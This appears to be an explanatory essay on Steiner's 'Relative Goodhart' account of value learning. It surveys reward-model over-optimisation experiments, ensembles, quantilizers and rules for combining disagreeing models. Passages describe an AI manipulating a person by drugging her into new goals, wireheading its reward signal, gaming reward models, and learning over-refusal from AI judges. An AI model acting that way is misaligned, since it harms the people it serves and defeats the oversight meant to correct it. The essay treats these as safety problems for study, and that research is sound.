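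*Goodhart: Endgame* concludes that the two forms of the law look alike only on easy problems. People can picture every position in noughts and crosses and know which ones they want, but they can't picture a whole galaxy. Instead, they apply simple preferences to the parts they understand, and these preferences often conflict. Steiner's example of a hard question is whether it would be good for someone to have her mind copied into a computer by a process that destroys her brain. Similar people might disagree, and the same person might answer differently if she had read certain books in a different order. According to Absolute Goodhart, there is a right answer, which the AI may have missed. In Steiner's version, several models of her give different answers, and an AI that acts on one model may do something terrible according to the others.

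Relative Goodhart also covers a failure that is hard to describe as missing a target. Suppose an AI respects every clear human judgement, but whenever people's moral intuitions are evenly balanced, it picks the answer that leads to the most paperclips. No single decision goes against what people clearly want, but Steiner thinks the AI is still behaving badly, because it resolves their conflicts in a way they would reject. Someone who believes in true values could reply that these values include a view about how to resolve conflicts. But then the target would have to include people's meta-preferences, which can also conflict.

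### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model (the program that scores answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback) with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on these labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score, either by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one or by reinforcement learning, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

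The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score typically rose, levelled off and, especially with the smaller proxies, began to fall. When the researchers kept the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks when d equals α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for instance, the peak would come at a d of 2.5, with n at about 1,400. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

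This formula shows how the experiment differed from the calculation with two normal models. In the table above, B's score is between 0.92 and 0.96 times d in every row, so it rises almost linearly with d, as it would if β were zero. The experiment's β therefore measures how much worse the disagreements between real reward models were than independent normal noise.

The gold standard was itself a model, trained on human comparisons using assumptions about error. It was used in place of people because collecting so many human judgements would have been expensive. The experiment therefore shows one model of human judgement diverging from another when a system optimises for the first, as Relative Goodhart describes. It doesn't show that people would have rejected the same answers at the same point.

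Kobalczyk (2025) warns that rewards learned only from statistical associations may pick up features that merely accompany what users care about, because many features of a text are strongly correlated. If the more informative answers in the data are also longer, a model in which people like information and one in which they like length will predict the same comparisons. Their predictions will diverge once training produces long, uninformative answers. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the difference, but comparisons that include short, informative answers would.

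*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, argues more generally that a correlation between a proxy and a target does not show whether the target will keep improving as the proxy is optimised more strongly. It proposes to answer this with causal models of feedback systems, such as the governor that adjusts an engine's steam supply. Feedback may also keep two models of a person in agreement. If the smoker coughs badly after a heavy night and cuts down for a week, her choices stay fairly close to what is good for her health. An AI that gave her a perfect cough medicine would remove this feedback, and a model based on her choices could then diverge widely from one based on her health.

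### Model splintering

Armstrong uses the broader term *model splintering* for cases where the features and concepts of one model of the world break down in a new situation or in a more accurate model. In his formal version, a model consists of a set of features with their possible values, a set of environments, which are combinations of these values, and a probability distribution over these environments. Temperature, for instance, is a feature whose value can be any positive number.

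Suppose a model of the smoker has two features, whether she inhales smoke and whether she takes nicotine. As long as cigarettes are the only source of nicotine, the model gives zero probability to one without the other. She might want to quit to avoid smoke or to avoid nicotine, and nothing she does will depend on which it is. Nicotine pouches let her take nicotine without inhaling smoke, so her choices could then depend on which one she wants to avoid.

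| Evening | Smoke | Nicotine | Reward if she wants to avoid smoke | Reward if she wants to avoid nicotine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has a cigarette | Yes | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| She has nothing | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| She has a nicotine pouch | No | Yes | 0 | −1 |

She may have had no view about the third row before pouches existed. If so, an AI can't find out which of the two things she wanted all along, because the question has no answer.

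Armstrong treats several problems in AI safety as examples of splintering. A Goodhart problem occurs when the chosen measure stops matching the desired behaviour. In *wireheading*, an AI takes control of its reward signal, which then no longer matches the desired behaviour. Even the word "friendly", applied to an AI, is well defined only in typical situations.

Steiner credits Armstrong with the idea that Goodhart's law is model splintering for values. The distinction is still useful because splintering doesn't require optimisation. For example, a manufacturer could cause splintering by introducing nicotine pouches without considering the smoker's values. Under Goodhart's law, an AI optimising hard for one model also has a reason to seek out situations where models splinter, because that is where its own model's score can rise furthest above the others.

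### Is the change only verbal?

Steiner compares two models instead of comparing a proxy with true values. He thinks this change matters because nobody knows the true values, whereas everything about a comparison between two models can be known. The arithmetic stays the same, since the best of 1,000 options scores 4.6 and 2.3 whether the second score comes from true values or from another model. One could therefore object that he has only relabelled the proxy and the target, and he admits that the change may look boring.

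*All I know is Goodhart* considers a strong form of the law, in which maximising the proxy leaves the true utility lower than under some default policy. It shows that this happens exactly when the gap between the proxy and the true utility grows by more than the proxy does. If a plan raises the proxy by 100 points, for example, the true utility falls only if the gap grows by more than 100. Nobody can check this condition when the true utility is unknown, but if a second explicit model of the human replaces it, an AI can calculate both scores before it acts. Even if *Take Goodhart Seriously* is right that developers can't locate the turning point for their true utility in advance, they can estimate where one explicit model's score begins to fall as another's rises.

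The change also affects what to expect in very unusual situations. Someone who believes in true values, but doesn't know which model captures them, has to accept that a bizarre world might really be superb if one model rates it that way. *Goodhart: Endgame* denies that any "indescribable heavenworld" exists where models of our preferences start to disagree. Steiner thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down there, and he considers that bad in itself. Two AIs with the same set of models could therefore choose differently, depending on which of these views their designers held.

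Still, an AI can compare only the models it has. If all of them leave out something people care about, they will agree on a plan that destroys it, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. Someone who believes in true values can say that all the models are mistaken. Steiner could say that some model nobody has considered yet would meet our standards and rate the plan as bad. But he would then be judging the plan by the complete set of acceptable models, which nobody has fully inspected, much like the true values. His version of the law makes disagreements between known models easier to study, but the problem of missing models remains about as hard as before.

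The practical advice may not depend much on which view is right. In a comment on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a later post by Steiner, one reader suggested that researchers should study human values as they would any soft science. They would avoid Goodhart's law by not trusting a model outside the range in which experiments support it. Someone who believes in true values could accept this too, because an untested model may be wrong about those values.

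Another reader defended the usual form of the law as an impossibility result. A proof that something can't be done is more convincing when it assumes more favourable conditions. On this view, Goodhart's law assumes that people have true values and that a good proxy for them exists, and shows that optimising the proxy is dangerous even then. If people have no true values, the reader argued, the difficulty remains and may become worse or at least different.

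Giving up true values doesn't make an AI safe, as this defence holds. But whether the existence of true values is the most favourable case, as the defence also assumes, depends on what counts as success. Landing anywhere within a region is easier than hitting a single point, so a proof that an AI will miss the point doesn't show that it will miss the region. Suppose an AI succeeds whenever the result is a clear improvement according to every acceptable model. Then, in the calculation with two normal models, the option that scores highest on A will usually be a success, even though it scores only half as well on B as the best option for B would. But acceptable models may conflict so sharply that no option is good according to all of them, whereas true values would at least provide a right answer. For the smoker on a bad evening, the cigarette is better according to one model and abstaining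 is better according to the other, so she may be worse off in this respect than a person with true values that are merely hard to find.

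## Choosing actions when acceptable models disagree

An AI that serves the smoker has to act even when acceptable models of her disagree, so it needs a rule that turns the models' ratings into one decision. Steiner would also like the AI to stay mostly in situations where acceptable models of her roughly agree about what she values, so that the choice of rule makes little difference. He calls this range of situations the *domain of validity* of a person's preferences.

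He also considers a simpler definition of a model's domain, in which each model comes with stated limits. Newtonian mechanics, for example, might come with a rule against using it above a tenth of the speed of light. This definition is easier for people to keep in mind, but he finds it clumsy in abstract arguments. If agreement between models defines the domain instead, an AI can trust its models less and less as their disagreement grows, and the domain needs no sharp boundary.

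The models have to agree about her preferences as well as her behaviour. Two models might predict the same smoking behaviour and still disagree about whether she wants to smoke. Her bad evenings therefore lie outside the domain, even though they are not unusual. A new vaccine may lie inside it, because every acceptable model of her includes a wish not to fall ill.

### Ten ratings of a meal

Steiner uses the choice of a meal to show why an AI might leave the domain. Suppose the AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8. If all ten models rate a plain meal at 7, an AI that chooses by the average will serve the strange one. The more meals it searches through, the more likely it is to find one that a single model rates absurdly high.

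Steiner wants a rule that weights pessimistic ratings more than optimistic ones, or one that penalises variance. Such rules can rank options differently. The table adds a curry that nine models rate at 9 and the tenth rates at 0, because only the tenth gives weight to a remark the person once made about nuts.

| Rule | Strange meal | Plain meal | Curry | What the AI serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
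| Mean | 101.8 | 7 | 8.1 | Strange meal |
| Median | 2 | 7 | 9 | Curry |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | 0 | Plain meal |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 7 | 5.4 | Plain meal |

The median ignores a single very low rating as readily as a single very high one, so choosing by it would serve the curry even if the remark was about an allergy. Under the minimum, any one model can rule out a meal, so a badly built model that rates everything except bread at 0 would keep the person on bread. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean can reject a meal that every model rates higher than the alternative. If nine models rate a meal at 7 and one rates it at 1,000, it scores −191.6 and loses to a meal that all ten rate at 1.

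### When an unlikely reading wins

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar trap in an appendix on manipulation. An AI considers two readings of a person. In the likely one, her goals stay the same whatever the AI does to her. In the unlikely one, which has probability ε, her real goal becomes whatever the AI makes her pursue. If the AI leaves her alone, the two readings agree. If it changes her, the expected reward is ε times her success at the new goal, plus (1 − ε) times what she still achieves of the old ones. The AI can choose a new goal that is very easy to achieve.

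As an invented example, let ε be 0.01 and let leaving her alone be worth 10. The AI could instead drug her so that all she wants is to watch a candle burn. Drugging her is worth 2,000 on the unlikely reading and 5 on the likely one, so its expected reward is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 24.95. This is more than 10, so the AI drugs her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however improbable, because the promised reward is so large.

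If values are capped at 100 under every reading, the drug is worth only 5.95 and the AI leaves her alone. But a cap does not stop milder interference. Changing her in a way that lowers the value by only half a unit under the likely reading would be worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, which is still more than 10. A simpler remedy is to exclude the unlikely reading as unacceptable, since hardly anyone wants an AI to assume that they really want whatever it drugs them into wanting. The AI's designers would then rely on a normative assumption rather than on the rule for combining models.

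### Whether caution depends on there being no true model

Steiner thinks this kind of caution makes sense only if no model is the true one. If one of the ten models of the diner were correct and the AI didn't know which, the AI should update the models' probabilities on the evidence and average their ratings, weighted by those probabilities. With equal probabilities, the strange meal would be a good bet. But if none of them is the true model, the rating of 1,000 is an extreme result from one of several acceptable descriptions rather than a one-in-ten chance of bliss, and people may want the AI to discount it. Steiner says he doesn't want one way of modelling him to return "super-duper-happy" while other reasonable ways return "confused".

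But someone who believes in true values can also have good reasons for caution. One is the *optimizer's curse*, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Suppose the true ratings of meals follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. If a model's error for familiar meals has a standard deviation of 1, a Bayesian correction shrinks a rating of 9 to 5 + 4 × 4/5 = 8.2. If its error for strange meals has a standard deviation of 100, the correction shrinks a rating of 1,000 to about 5.4. An AI that averages corrected ratings will therefore serve the familiar meal.

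Steiner agrees that an AI correcting for the curse should stick close to its data. But the correction can't help if, after every adjustment, the AI still thinks there is a 10% chance that the meal really deserves 1,000. An AI that averages would then still choose the strange meal, which Steiner would refuse.

The size of a rating may also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all of one model's ratings by 100 leaves its ranking of meals unchanged but lets it dominate the average. Adding a constant to one model's ratings can change which meal has the highest minimum rating. Suppose model A rates soup 3 and stew 6, while model B rates soup 6 and stew 4. Stew has both the higher mean and the higher minimum. If we add 10 to both of A's ratings, stew still has the higher mean, but soup now has the higher minimum, 6 to 4.

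In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to deal with reward models whose scores had different offsets. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same question, so each model's scores for that question can include a different constant. The researchers therefore trained the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. This convention makes the minimum and median across models usable, but it doesn't establish that one unit is worth the same to the person on every model. *Goodhart: Endgame* lists comparing models that describe the world in different terms as an unsolved problem of value learning.

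An AI could avoid having to put the models' values on a common scale by departing from a default only when every model prefers another action, much as Bernheim and Rangel keep only the comparisons that a person's choices never contradict. On the smoker's bad evening, the AI would then always follow the default. If the default is to leave the packet on the table, she will probably smoke, and if it is to lock the packet away, she won't.

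Ordinary risk aversion also supports caution. Someone who believes in true values might dislike gambling with something so important, and count each tenfold increase in a rating as an equal gain. A 90% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of 1,000 would then be worth about as much as a certain 3.7, making the plain meal clearly better. One could object that if the ratings are utilities in the economist's sense, they already reflect her attitude to risk, so this calculation counts it twice. She would then need a separate reason to be cautious about being wrong about her values.

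In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give a rule for valuing options when the AI is uncertain about the reward. They imagine an adversary who can make low rewards more likely but incurs a penalty for moving away from the AI's own probabilities. The AI should then value an option at −τ ln E[e^(−r/τ)], where r is the uncertain reward, E is the average over the AI's probabilities, and τ sets the size of the penalty. This value approaches the mean reward as τ grows and the minimum as τ nears zero. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula is the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

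The formula values the strange meal at about 67 when τ is 1,000, 12.5 when τ is 100, and 3.1 when τ is 10. The plain meal scores higher whenever τ is below about 47. Unlike a penalty on variance, the formula never values an option below its lowest rating. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version from a different principle, which would value the strange meal at about 770 when τ is 100. Uncertainty about a true reward therefore doesn't force an AI to be either cautious or bold. Hahami and colleagues choose the cautious version to protect against errors in the reward model.

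Steiner is right that the two views can recommend different actions, but the difference is narrower than he suggests. If there is a true model, evidence for it should make an AI less cautious, and finding such evidence may be very valuable. On Steiner's view, all ten models might remain acceptable however much the AI learned, leaving it no reason to become bolder. But the absence of true values doesn't require caution. An adventurous person might want an AI to gamble occasionally on the model of her that rates an action most highly, and by Steiner's own standard the AI should take this meta-preference into account.

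### Experiments with groups of reward models

Engineers have tested several of these rules on ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reused the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which replaces human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the gold model's judgements, because human judges disagree roughly that often. They then had a language model produce up to 12,500 answers to each question and selected the one whose ensemble scores had the highest mean, minimum, or mean minus a multiple of the variance.

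With accurate judgements, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and none led to over-optimisation. With the reversed judgements, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the gold score eventually began to fall under the mean, though not under the two cautious rules. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times as large, and it noticeably reduced performance.

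Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy judgements, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimised the mean score, but only by about 20% when it was penalised for variance. Optimising the mean pushed the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagreed, as Steiner's meal example would suggest. The gold model is the true standard in this experiment by design, so the results also show that caution can help when a true reward exists.

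Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and reached less optimistic conclusions. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. In one test on summaries, an ensemble built on five different language models beat the untrained system 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 85.3% for single reward models. Using the mean of an ensemble's scores usually worked as well as any other rule, or nearly as well, while using the minimum was worse overall.

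The ensembles also failed in ways that no rule for combining scores could have prevented. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so they could not be detected by looking for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training produces answers very unlike the original data, and that all the reward models misjudge these answers in the same way.

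*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains mathematically why adding more judges may not help. If J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

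They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge scores answers with lists three points too high. The scores would be the same if lists really made answers three points better and the judges were right. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct. There is no such program for the smoker's values. Steiner could say that the ensemble is missing an acceptable model, such as one based on readers who find the lists formulaic.

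*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging a reward model's scores over several training runs helps because it brings them closer to the intended scores. The closer they are, the more of the improvement from training carries over to the intended goal. However, ensembles tend to take more computing resources to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out.

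Shared errors remain a problem even when the models come from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on mathematics problems with the average verdict of four evaluators as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' verdicts kept getting more favorable. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when AI judges share a doubt, a model trained on their scores turns that doubt into a refusal, and that using a jury of judges does not remove the effect.

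The correlation can be strong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on answering legal questions rather than scoring answers, a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

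These experiments are only a partial test of Steiner's proposal. Reward models that differ only in their random seeds make the same assumptions about human error, so an ensemble of them resembles ten copies of the craving model with slightly different estimates of the craving's strength. Those copies could agree closely about the smoker and still all be unacceptable to someone who regards the craving as one of her desires. A better test would combine reward models that make different assumptions, such as some that treat flattery as a bias and others that treat it as a real preference.

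### Searching less hard

An AI can also avoid extreme options by limiting its search. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of options that people consider safe, such as the plans they ordinarily make. It ranks these options using its model and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. Steiner describes this as treating the model's score as a proxy that should be trusted only in everyday cases, where it has worked.

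A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans is at most 100 times as likely to choose any particular plan as it would be if it picked from the whole distribution. Suppose one ordinary plan in 100,000 would be a disaster, but the model mistakenly rates it above all the others. An AI that always takes the highest-rated plan would choose the disaster whenever its search included it, while the quantilizer would choose it one time in 1,000.

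The same limit applies to good plans. If one ordinary plan in a million would lead to a cure for a disease, the quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. If scores are normally distributed, a random choice from the top 20% of plans is on average 1.4 standard deviations better than an ordinary plan, one from the top 1% is 2.7 better, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. Steiner thinks even choosing from the top 1% is far too weak for problems that people find hard.

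Repeated use also makes a quantilizer less mild. If it makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 1%, a particular sequence of ten can be up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as in ordinary life. And a quantilizer doesn't help when the models disagree about familiar options. The smoker's ordinary evenings include some with cigarettes and some without, and to rank those evenings the AI must already have chosen between the models.

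### Supervision, limits and imitation

*Goodhart: Endgame* assesses three broader approaches by whether they respond to the whole range of human values, let people express their meta-preferences, keep the world from changing in ways the AI was not trained for, and avoid obviously bad results.

In the first approach, people supervise the AI so closely that cheating works out worse for it than honesty. The dolphins' trainers, for example, could have inspected the whole pool before handing out fish. Steiner thinks this approach works slowly as long as people understand what the AI is doing, but fails dramatically when they don't. Tools for explaining an AI's reasoning would help, but building good ones would require learning how people want things explained, which raises many of the same problems as value learning. He also worries that a supervised AI might behave well without learning to reason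 about people the way they want.

Other proposals limit an AI's side effects, its power or how hard it optimises. These limits help to keep the AI within the domain of validity, but they do little about bad options inside it and could hinder large changes that people want. Another technique might handle the bad options, but Steiner doubts that meta-preferences can be split between techniques in this way, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI works. People can usually make one of these limits tighter or looser, but they can't turn it into a different kind of limit.

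An AI could also imitate human patterns of thought but think faster and for longer. Steiner thinks this would work quite well if anyone could build it, since the AI would share a broad range of human values and use something like human judgement about extremes. But competition with other AIs might push its developers to extend it well beyond human thinking, and its behaviour might then no longer reflect the values of its human-like parts. Someone would also have to decide what counts as an improvement in reasoning. An AI that imitated the smoker would presumably share her conflicting desires, wanting to quit at breakfast and to smoke after a bad day.

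### What lies outside the domain

Keeping an AI inside the domain of validity would be a great waste if the best possible worlds lay outside it. Steiner denies that any heavenworld is hidden there, and this follows from his premises. Such a world would have to be truly excellent for people even though the acceptable models of them disagreed about it. If there are no true values, the world has no true excellence that those models could fail to capture.

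Steiner's further claim, that it is bad for human preferences to break down far outside the domain, does not follow. It depends on people now wanting to live in a world where their preferences still make sense, as most probably do. History also suggests that the domain's boundary can move. A twelfth-century farmer had few preferences that applied to anaesthetics or cities of ten million people, and acceptable models of him might have disagreed about whether he would want his descendants to live with them. Most of his descendants seem glad to have anaesthetics. Steiner could reply that the change took centuries, so people could extend their preferences a little at a time. His claim would then count against sending people far outside the domain all at once, but not against expanding it gradually.

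A commenter on the post suggested that people already trust their own future preferences in strange situations, since they have no alternative. Steiner answered that he would not trust his own evaluations there, especially if something had picked the situations because his evaluations of them were strange. He would expect a trustworthy AI to look at such situations and avoid them. The commenter agreed about situations picked in that way, but objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future will differ from the past whatever an AI does, particularly if people want AIs to invent new technologies.

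Steiner's definition of the domain answers part of this objection. The models can agree about what people want from a technology even when it is entirely new, as with the vaccine. The objection is much stronger for technologies that change people themselves. Suppose most of a woman's friends have had their minds copied into computers, and an AI must advise her whether to follow them. Even if she refuses, she will live in a world unlike any she has known. One model of her rates copying at 90 and refusing at 20, and another rates copying at −50 and refusing at 10. Copying has the higher mean rating, 20 to 15, but refusing has the higher minimum, 10 to −50.

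Both calculations assume that the two models use the same scale, and there are few familiar cases to check this against. The AI might do better to look for a step she could reverse, or give her time to talk to her friends and form a view. But if she is dying, delaying may have the same effect as refusing, and she will have no later chance to change her mind.
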